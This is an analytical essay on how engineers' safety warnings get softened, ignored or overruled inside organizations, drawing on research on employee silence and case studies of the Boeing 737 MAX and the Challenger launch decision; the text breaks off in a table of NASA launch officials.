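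Much of this evidence relies on employees describing both their beliefs and their own behavior. Pessimistic people may give gloomy answers about both, which would make the link between beliefs and behavior look stronger than it is. Asking supervisors instead would not solve the problem, because they can't know about concerns that nobody raised with them. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* notes that earlier research tended to take either the employee's view or the manager's, though the two may disagree.

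### How a warning loses force on the way up

People also dislike passing on bad news even when nobody threatens them. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, from the expression "to keep mum". According to Milliken and colleagues, the messenger's own discomfort is enough to cause the reluctance. Hierarchy appears to make it worse. Several studies from the 1960s and 1970s found that subordinates played down negative information when reporting to their superiors.

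Softening is harder to notice than silence because a report still arrives. For example, at the elevator company whose relay stuck twice in 400 cold-chamber cycles, the test engineer drafts a memo saying that the relay stuck, that a brake might fail in winter, and that the company should hold shipments until it finds the cause. She can't explain the failures, so she deletes the sentence about shipments before sending the memo.

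Her supervisor gets on well with the designer who chose the relay, and he half suspects that the test rig is at fault. He reports "two anomalies in cold testing, cause unknown". The department manager doesn't want the director to be caught unprepared in a meeting, so she tells him about the anomalies privately. On her slide, she writes that 99.5% of the cold cycles succeeded. The director, who has nine other products to cover, tells the head of products that testing is on schedule, with some minor items under review.

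When the supervisor rewrote the memo, he left out the possibility that a brake might fail, and none of the managers after him could have put it back without asking the engineer. Nobody in this chain lied, and 398 of the 400 cycles did succeed.

Suppose, for example, that the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the relay is dangerous, and the head of products would stop shipments at 15%. Each manager between them lowers the estimate by a quarter, which might seem to the managers like reasonable caution about an unproven fault.

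| After | Estimated chance of danger |
|---|---|
| Test engineer | 30% |
| Supervisor | 22.5% |
| Department manager | 16.9% |
| Director | 12.7% |

The shipments continue, though the head of products would have stopped them if the estimate had passed through one fewer manager. He may well know that his managers soften bad news, but he can't reliably correct for it because he doesn't know who changed what. If he more than doubled every estimate to compensate, he would overreact to the ones that reached him unchanged.

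One way around this is to speak directly to someone who can act. INFORMS's *Speaking Up and Getting Results* (2023) reports that employees who took ideas to managers with the authority and resources to act on them saw 12% to 15% more implementation and better sales afterward. Taking ideas to peers was associated with a 10% decrease. The research concerned sales ideas, though, and an engineer often needs to talk to her peers first, because they may know what caused a fault such as a stuck relay.

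### Managers who hear only agreement

Employees' caution only partly explains their silence. In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken published a theory of "organizational silence", in which most employees keep quiet about problems that many of them can see. They trace this silence to top managers who fear criticism, especially from subordinates, and who hold unstated beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. *Sounds of Silence* is their shorter account of the theory.

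Managers with these beliefs see little reason to ask for opinions. When somebody objects to a plan, these managers assume the person feels threatened by it or hasn't understood it. Employees notice, talk to one another, and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless. They say less, and the managers mistake their silence for agreement.

Employees can come to share a mistaken belief that speaking up is risky. Morrison and Milliken give the example of an employee who disagrees with management and soon afterward misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may link the two events even if they are unrelated. As the story spreads, people who have never met the employee learn to keep quiet.

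This argument is theoretical, but other findings fit it. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept a concern to themselves, 26 said colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken cite an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. Those supervisors are usually the first to hear an engineer's warning, and many apparently feel the same pressure not to pass it on.

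They also suggest that silence is more likely in companies that have many levels of management, executives who have worked together for a long time, or a strategy that emphasizes low cost. Large engineering companies often have at least one of these features.

### What happens to people who raise concerns

In a 2012 article, Ethan Burris used a field study and two experiments to compare how managers judge people who speak up to challenge existing practice and people who speak up to support it. The field study used data on 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. Across the three studies, managers rated people who challenged existing practice as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. Managers' views of how loyal and how threatening the speaker was helped explain the difference.

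The restaurant data alone could mean that weak performers complain more, but the experiments make it less likely that this is the whole explanation. A technical warning nearly always counts as a challenge because it implies that something a manager approved may be unsafe.

The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study of employees who raised objections or pointed out risks. According to Hurst, one of the researchers, employees on good terms with their leaders did not do so more often or get a better hearing, although the researchers had expected both.

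Nieberle and Fladerer (2025), in *Voice Echoes*, reviewed 238 studies of what happens after employees speak up. Researchers separate suggestions for improvement from concerns about harm, and the two seem to affect the speaker differently. People who made suggestions felt prouder and less drained, while those who raised concerns felt more anxious and more drained, and being drained made them less likely to speak up again. The one exception was a study in which people felt some relief immediately after raising a concern in a meeting. Nieberle and Fladerer warn that concerns have been studied less than suggestions and that the results partly conflict.

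Speaking up can also have drawbacks when managers respond well. In one study in the review, managers gave employees who suggested ideas the job of carrying them out, and the extra work made some regret speaking up. In another, employees whose managers supported their ideas felt that coworkers envied them. An engineer who reports a fault may reasonably expect to spend the next month investigating it on top of her normal work, which would discourage reporting even in a company where nobody has suffered retaliation. But people felt more respected when a manager adopted their idea and let them keep the credit.

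Companies that don't distinguish suggestions from concerns can misread their own records. A company that receives hundreds of suggestions a year through a suggestion program could conclude that its employees speak freely, even if the same employees keep quiet about hazards.

### Psychological safety and attempts to change behavior

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up. Edmondson had already found that some hospital teams discussed medication errors openly while others hid them. To measure psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, asking, for example, whether their team held mistakes against people. She also asked managers who received each team's work but were not on the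 team to rate it.

Teams that felt safer did more of what Edmondson calls learning behavior, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. The correlation between safety and learning behavior was 0.80 when team members rated their own learning and 0.60 when the outside managers rated it. The second figure is more reliable because members who like their team may rate it highly on every question. It is still high for a correlation between ratings by different groups. The outside managers also rated the safer teams' performance higher, with a correlation of 0.47.

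Edmondson reasoned that people admit errors when they expect no rejection and believe the team can make good use of the information. This is close to the distinction between fear and futility. Once she controlled for psychological safety, confidence in the team's abilities had no separate link with learning behavior. This doesn't show that fear matters more than futility, because she asked only whether the team could achieve its own goals. Engineers who think speaking up is futile usually doubt that a senior manager would act on a warning, which she didn't ask about.

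Teams also felt safer when their leader coached them (a correlation of 0.63) and when they had enough resources and information (0.70). People who argue for training managers to be more open usually cite these figures. The figures are suggestive, but Edmondson did not assign some leaders to coach and others not to. Coaching may make a team feel safe, or a team whose members already trust one another may be easier to coach.

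Other evidence hints that managers can make a difference. One study in the *Voice Echoes* review found that encouragement from a manager reduced the anxiety people felt after raising a concern. Knoll and colleagues point to research in which workshops persuaded participants that intelligence can grow with learning, which shows that people can revise beliefs they normally take for granted. But an employee who drops the rule about not embarrassing the boss may be penalized if the boss hasn't changed too, a risk that doesn't arise when people revise beliefs about their own intelligence.

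Knoll and colleagues also doubt the usual approach to silence, which addresses what employees consciously think about the risks and benefits. A course that explains the hotline and the policy against retaliation may not change the automatic rules. Morrison and Milliken would focus more on managers, who they say should regularly ask for criticism and reward people who bring risky information. Where silence is well established, they suggest bringing in new top managers. They derive these proposals from their theory and offer no evidence from companies that tried them.

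A course on openness for managers could easily look more successful than it is, because staff who rate their managers higher in surveys afterward may only have learned what the company wants to hear. A more convincing test would randomly choose which managers take the course first, then count how many specific concerns reach someone with the authority to act and how many get an answer.

### Are engineers different?

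Few of these studies separate engineers from other employees, so most conclusions about engineers have to be inferred from people in offices, restaurants and hospitals. Professional status doesn't seem to make people much more likely to speak up. Detert, Burris and David Harrison found no difference in withholding by education or income among 439 full-time employees, according to someselectedstories' summary of *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*.

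The most relevant evidence comes from technical workplaces. At the manufacturer Edmondson studied, engineers developed new products in teams with people from marketing and finance. Members of one team spoke openly in meetings and talked to more than a hundred customers, which led them to adjust the project's goal. On another team, some members wanted to carry out management's assignment without questioning it, because they "were worried about getting their hands slapped". A senior manager said this team checked with customers too late. Two teams can't establish a pattern, but both worked under the same company's formal policies.

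The rule about having solid data probably affects engineers more than most people, because their training teaches them to distrust claims without evidence and their colleagues judge them by how well they follow that standard. The habit is valuable in design calculations, but it can delay a warning for a long time, because an engineer with two odd readings feels she has nothing to report until she has explained them. Edmondson's HR Magazine article describes a study of US manufacturing and service companies in which Enno Siemsen and colleagues found that psychological safety helped people speak up even when they lacked confidence in what they knew.

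Engineers also rely on one another for unwritten information. A research engineer Milliken's team interviewed kept quiet because he did not want to offend a partner at his firm who gave him "access to a lot of information". Losing that access would make him worse at his job and less likely to notice later problems.

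## Who received the warnings about Boeing's 737 MAX

Several people at Boeing raised concerns about the 737 MAX before its first fatal crash. They emailed colleagues, logged a problem after a test flight, and in one case wrote to the general manager of the 737 program. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing another 157. On both flights, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

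Much of what we know about who warned whom comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen interviews. It strongly criticizes Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, and Boeing disputes some of its interpretations. But it quotes emails and meeting notes written years before the crashes, so hindsight can't have changed their wording, though it may have influenced which ones the staff chose.

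### What MCAS could do

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them in a different place, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

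A MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS would push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. After the pilot brought the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After the change, Boeing did not analyze what would happen if one or more parts failed.

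Sensor failure was a realistic possibility. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had built a more cautious MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let a pilot override it by pulling back on the stick.

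MAX pilots could stop MCAS by flipping two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. On the Lion Air plane's second-to-last flight, an extra pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the switches. The captain logged the alerts he had seen but not the use of the switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on their flight.

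A useful warning to Boeing's managers would have been roughly that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time, and that some pilots would need more than ten seconds to stop it. By the middle of 2016, people at Boeing had raised or recorded each of these points, but in separate emails, tests and meetings.

### Five questions about the design

The table lists the main concerns about MCAS that Boeing staff raised before the FAA certified the plane in March 2017. An authorized representative is a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to act on its behalf.

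| Date | Concern | Who raised it, and how | Answer or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Will all pilots react quickly enough? | Engineer, by email to two test pilots | Boeing kept assuming a four-second reaction |
| December 2015 | Can a single faulty sensor cause trouble? | Authorized representative, by email to colleagues | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 13, 2016 | MCAS undid the pilot's adjustments in flight | Test pilot, later through the problem-tracking system | A minor change, with no more flight tests |
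| June 15, 2016 | What if the sensor data are wrong? | The same representative, by email | MCAS "shuts down immediately" |
| June 16, 2016 | Is repeated activation a safety issue? | Another engineer, by email | Probably not |

The 2012 email followed simulator sessions in which the stabilizer moved without a command during a tight turn. One pilot, with good teamwork, dealt with it in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the plane. The engineer asked whether training would make pilots fast enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognize the problem in time and should therefore classify it as catastrophic.

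That classification mattered because FAA guidance says the failure of one component should never produce a catastrophic condition, so the higher rating would have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor. Boeing settled on a lower rating that did not require a second sensor. It assumed that pilots would treat an unexpected MCAS activation like a familiar stabilizer fault and respond within four seconds, the FAA's own assumption. A group of international regulators later looked for studies supporting the FAA's figures and found none.

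One slow pilot out of two is weak evidence of how often airline crews would be slow, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, especially as the real emergency would be harder. A failed sensor also sets off other alarms, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all of them at once. Boeing staff copied the ten-second figure into at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018, but recording it did not require anyone to act on it.

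In December 2015 the authorized representative asked colleagues whether the plane was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures with the MCAS implementation" or whether some check took place. The plane was 15 months from certification, and MCAS still had its original, weaker design. According to the committee, his colleagues dismissed the question.

He tried again the following June, when a test pilot flying at low speed found MCAS working against him. The representative saw in the flight data that MCAS was making the plane oscillate, and he recommended putting the problem through Boeing's fault-tracking process. He also asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague told him, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down at once. An engineer who gets a quick, plausible answer from someone who seems to know the system has little reason to take the question elsewhere.

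Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning the stabilizer would be far out of position. This is close to what happened in both crashes.

On June 22 a review meeting took up both concerns. The notes describe the pilot's difficulty as an "easy fix" with "no real requirement violation". The participants also accepted that a sensor falsely reading high could activate MCAS, which contradicted what the representative had heard a week earlier. They decided that other systems would also react to the failure, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that Boeing did not need to redesign it.

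Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and had concluded that a crew could manage it with well-known techniques. This is a more serious defense than saying nobody thought of the problem, but it means the decision depended on how fast pilots would react, which the 2012 test had put in doubt. The question about requirements was a poor substitute for the question of reaction time, because a design can meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

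None of this reached Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, who approved the redesign in March 2016. He told the committee that when he signed off, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the program's engineers, all of whom he said worked for him, though none formally reported to him.

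Boeing missed another chance in August 2017, when it discovered that an alert did not work on most MAX planes, eventually more than 80% of the fleet. The alert was supposed to tell pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed. Boeing sent a problem report to its software supplier, and an authorized representative agreed to leave the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce a new version of the MAX. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and by the time of the Lion Air crash it had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, although it was part of the approved design. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it could have helped the crew suspect a bad sensor.

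### Representatives of the FAA on Boeing's payroll

The engineer who asked about the single sensor also represented the FAA at Boeing, which should have given his question more weight. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so US law lets it delegate much of the work to qualified employees of the manufacturer. Under this system, called delegated certification, selected employees at a company with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA. By law, they must act independently of the company in that role, although the company still pays them.

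The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification work to Boeing as development went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%, including the work on MCAS.

For a technical warning, an authorized representative is potentially a very good recipient. He understands the system, hears about problems early, and represents a body that can refuse to certify the plane. But he can pass a concern to the FAA only if he is willing to use the second role against the interests of the first. The House committee found four episodes in which representatives did not tell the FAA something important about the MAX:

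- In 2013 one agreed with a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.
- At least four knew about the ten-second reaction.
- In 2016 one raised the problem of repeated activation inside Boeing only.
- In 2017 one knew that the sensor alert did not work.

Staying silent did not always break a rule, since representatives did not have to pass on every safety concern. When colleagues had explained a concern away, there seemed to be nothing left to report. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review of how Boeing had certified MCAS. They found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violations.

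The 2013 plan affected how the FAA initially classified MCAS. According to notes from the meeting, if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. Boeing's lawyer told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. According to the same record, Boeing would use the name internally and describe the system to outsiders as part of the older system.

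A survey that Boeing ran in November 2016 suggests that many of the employees who represented the FAA felt a conflict between the two roles. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey didn't measure how many people gave in to pressure. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, both knew of the survey but told the committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

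A Boeing engineer who got past Boeing's managers and warned the FAA might have met the same problems there. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the 2016 redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the agency's other offices. Hours after Boeing approved the redesign, another FAA office agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that it had become more powerful. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor on other matters, including the MAX's rudder cables. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents thought that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason people did not report them.

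### Ed Pierson and the factory

Ed Pierson warned about how Boeing was building the plane. He was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, and a retired Navy squadron commander. On June 9, 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program, to ask for a meeting. He wrote that schedule pressure was damaging quality control, that "all my internal warning bells are going off", and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane.

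The two men met in Campbell's office five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would temporarily stop production if it had safety problems like these, and he recalled Campbell replying, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production and brought back retired employees to keep the line moving. The Lion Air plane crashed about three months after the meeting.

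Halting production at Renton in July 2018 would not in itself have corrected MCAS, because MCAS relied on one sensor even in a MAX built perfectly to its design. The sensor that misled MCAS on the Lion Air flight was a replacement that a repair shop in Florida had rebuilt and a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the day before. Pierson was right to be alarmed about the factory, but his emails are poor evidence that anyone warned Boeing of the fault that brought the planes down.

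Pierson's warnings are better evidence about the last of the five steps, decision. He recognized a problem, wrote it down, and took it straight to someone with authority over the program, so no chain of managers softened his message on the way up. He got a private conversation, but nothing changed. A hotline would probably have sent his concern to the same office, unless it had a separate line to the board.

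### A complaint that came after the crashes

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who worked on cockpit systems, filed his formal ethics complaint in 2019, after both crashes, though he is sometimes listed among the people who warned about the MAX. Part of the complaint concerned synthetic airspeed, a computer's independent estimate of the plane's speed that can reveal a faulty sensor. Boeing already used synthetic airspeed on the 787.

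Ewbank alleged that managers had rejected synthetic airspeed for the MAX because of its cost and the risk that pilots would need more training. Emails from February 2013 that the House committee obtained support his main claim that an engineer proposed the system and management rejected it for those reasons. This was a real design concern raised in time, though Ewbank wrote that nobody could say for certain whether the system would have prevented the accidents. The 2013 proposal went through ordinary engineering discussion. The ethics channel received only the later allegation about how managers had handled it, which looks much more like a misconduct report than a technical warning.

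### What Boeing built afterward

In 2019 Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal where employees can confidentially report concerns about product safety, quality, workplace safety or ethics. It later promoted the portal to the people who act for the FAA, now called unit members, as an additional place to report undue pressure. In 2022 unit members also got their own ombudsperson. All Boeing engineers now ultimately report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive, and a permanent board committee oversees safety.

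The new reporting line deals fairly directly with Teal's problem of being responsible for engineers who did not work for him. Speak Up is harder to match to what went wrong. The representative who asked about the sensor in 2015 and 2016 needed someone to check the answer he got, since he already had a place to send his question. If the portal's staff had received the question, they might well have forwarded it to the same engineers who had already told him that MCAS would shut down.

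Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's arrangements in 2020, and a panel of experts chosen by the FAA began work in March 2023. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analyzed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the panel's February 2024 report, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

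Interviews can show how a channel fails, but the panel's report rarely gives numbers, so readers can't tell what share of employees distrusted Speak Up. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If the briefings had any effect, they probably made people more guarded, which makes it more striking that interviewees still criticized the channel.

### Every route led back to a manager

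The panel found that managers with power over an employee's pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports, including reports from within their own chain of command. This made some employees hesitate to report for fear of retaliation. The arrangement also makes the channel less reliable when nobody intends to retaliate. A manager who approved a design, or who will miss a deadline if someone reopens it, has to judge whether a concern about it is serious, and may in good faith dismiss it too easily.

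Employees were also unsure which reporting system to use and when. Javier de Luis, a panel member and MIT lecturer whose sister died in one of the crashes, told senators that having multiple routes is good, but employees did not trust the ones they had. They doubted that the Speak Up portal would keep them anonymous and did not consistently hear what happened to their reports, so it did little to reduce their fear of reporting or their sense that it was futile. In the transcript of Cantwell's *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2024), another panel member, NASA's Tracy Dillinger, mentioned a survey in which 95% of respondents did not know who Boeing's chief of safety was.

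Given these doubts, most employees preferred to tell their manager. The expert panel thought this might work well, but it could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved such concerns. Managers did not consistently enter them in the company's safety system. Employees who used the portal instead could find that a manager was investigating their report.

Boeing had separated the group that manages unit members from the design engineers and the business units, and the panel judged that this reduced the opportunities for interference but did not remove them. Ordinary supervisors still controlled unit members' pay and careers and took part in the annual assessment of their work for the FAA. Unit members could also suffer when Boeing ranked employees for furloughs. Some engineers told the panel that they had a new supervisor on paper but still reported to the old one. Others said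 that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them assignments they had not asked for.

The panel recommended an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust, and timely feedback to anyone who reports a concern, including how Boeing resolved it. It also recommended that Boeing document and track safety concerns that employees raise informally with managers. It wanted a written process for concerns from flight and test crews, with a formal acknowledgment, a response from the appropriate level of management, and a record available to the FAA on request. Had that process existed in June 2016, a manager would have had to sign a response to the test pilot's complaint, and the FAA could have asked what evidence supported that response.

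De Luis most emphasized letting more people see a problem. He told senators that if enough people had looked at MCAS ten years earlier, someone would have objected to a system that could endanger the plane if one sensor failed. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that whistleblowers had objected and Boeing had not listened. The emails give both points some support. Colleagues answered the individual questions badly, and very few people had all the facts.

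The panel favored wider use of Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which the company, the union and the FAA all receive an employee's report and the employee is protected from punishment. Boeing already had one with its machinists' union in Washington state. Such programs work best for reporting one's own possible mistakes, such as a locking pin a mechanic may have left out. If a program also accepted design questions, an engineer could use it to report a doubt about software, and the FAA would at least see the report.

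Investigators disagree about how much unit members should tell the FAA. The House committee wanted to encourage them to take any design concern to the agency. The expert panel found that FAA staff were asking unit members about matters outside their delegated work, such as suppliers, and told the agency to stop. Boeing and the FAA could follow both pieces of advice by giving unit members a protected right to volunteer a concern without making them general informants. But a right to speak is weaker than a duty to report. None of the representatives who knew about the ten-second test mentioned it to the FAA, although they were free to do so.

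### After the door plug

On January 5, 2024, when the panel's work was nearly finished, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*. Nobody died. The NTSB's final report in 2025 traced the accident to the Renton factory, which Pierson had written about. Workers there had opened the plug so others could repair rivets, and the plane left without the four bolts that hold the plug in place. Nobody had made the required record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticized the FAA's supervision.

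Speak Up could have helped only if somebody had noticed and reported the missing bolts, or had reported earlier that workers were opening parts without recording it. The second kind of report is more realistic because weekly lapses in paperwork are visible long before they matter, though the people who skip it may come to see that as normal.

Boeing reported that Speak Up submissions rose by more than 500% in the first months of 2024 compared with the same period of 2023. The company saw this as progress toward a culture in which people report without fear. Submissions can also rise because employees are more worried or because there are more defects to find. Boeing did not publish how many of the extra reports led to a change.

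Boeing replied to the expert panel that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak but that "there is more work to do", according to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*. The panel had given the company six months to produce an action plan, but the FAA's administrator cut that to 90 days. Boeing delivered a plan at the end of May 2024 that promised more training, simpler manufacturing instructions and fewer defects passed along the production line. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

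An FAA enforcement case shows that the old conflict continued after the reorganization. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the plane did not meet the standards. The alleged pressure dates from the time of the panel's review, before Boeing's new plan, so the case can't show whether the later changes worked.

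The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025, and Boeing employees still certify planes on the agency's behalf as of 2026. Boeing adopted its safety management system voluntarily, but a 2024 FAA rule gives aircraft manufacturers until May 2027 to have one that meets federal requirements. The system must include a confidential way for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal.

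## How engineers' warnings were overruled before Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stop the boosters' seals from working. Unlike the Boeing employees who worried about MCAS, who each knew only part of the problem, Thiokol's engineers combined what they knew and presented it to the NASA managers responsible for the boosters. Before midnight, Thiokol's managers had withdrawn the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

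Seventeen years later, NASA engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's left wing, which a piece of foam had struck during launch, but never received any. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing another seven people.

President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the Challenger accident. Within weeks, it questioned the main participants, several of whom had good reason to defend themselves. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* quotes their testimony at length, including the points on which they contradict one another.

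### A seal that had to move quickly

Crews at Kennedy Space Center stacked each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping at each joint between segments, known as a field joint. When the rocket ignited, the pressure bent the metal and opened a gap, which the first ring had to fill within a fraction of a second. If the ring was too slow, gas would blow past it, which engineers called blow-by, and erode it before it could seal.

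Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said using a cold ring was like trying to shove a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

Thiokol told NASA in August 1985 that the second ring, the backup, would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, that its chances of sealing fell over the next 160, and that after 330 milliseconds there was only a slight chance it would hold. If the first ring was slow to seal, it could therefore be too late for the second to help. NASA had recognized in December 1982 that it could not count on the backup, and had formally listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

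In January 1985 a shuttle took off after a record cold spell, with its O-rings at an estimated 53°F. Gas got past the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol's engineers then squeezed a ring between two plates and moved the plates apart to imitate a joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real booster, gas pressure helps push the ring into place, so the test didn't mean that every joint would leak at 75°F.

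A flight that April alarmed the engineers again. In one of the nozzle joints, which had a different design from the field joints, the first ring never sealed and the gas damaged the second. On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the same thing could happen in a field joint and that the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". The April flight had launched at 75°F, so his argument did not depend on cold weather.

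Thiokol responded to the memo within three weeks by briefing NASA headquarters on the seals and setting up a task force to fix them. But Thiokol concluded in the briefing that the shuttle was safe to fly in the meantime, and the task force soon stalled. Robert Ebeling, who managed part of the booster program, opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" and complained that other departments were resisting. He came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. When the Rogers Commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." He had told other members of the task force.

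### The evening before the launch

The last warning began on the afternoon of January 27, when a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the forecast of about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met and decided that they were worried. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told Ebeling to involve Lund and said that engineers, not program managers, should make the decision.

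The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Kennedy and Marshall. Boisjoly and his colleagues presented their charts, and Lund concluded that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. Boisjoly could not say how much the risk would rise, only that conditions were moving "away from goodness".

NASA's managers objected to the recommendation. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by it but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, thought the data did not change the existing case for flying. Reports afterward quoted him as asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy said the quotation left out his point, which was that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch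 and the rule might ground the shuttle until spring.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching. Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, and Thompson used a sketch of the joint. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said the company had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision among themselves.

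At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later said he had made his case and managers were entitled to decide. McDonald, who was with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida, had argued for delay while the line was muted and did so again after the call ended. They told him it was not his concern but that they would pass his points on.

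### What the launch officials knew

NASA called the ranks of shuttle management Levels I, II and III. Mulloy and Reinartz were at Level III. The people who could stop the launch were above them, and this is what each had learned by the morning:

| Official | Position | What he knew of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | Some at Thiokol had objected, and the matter was settled |
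| Arnold Aldrich | Shuttle program manager, Level II | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight, Level I | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing |

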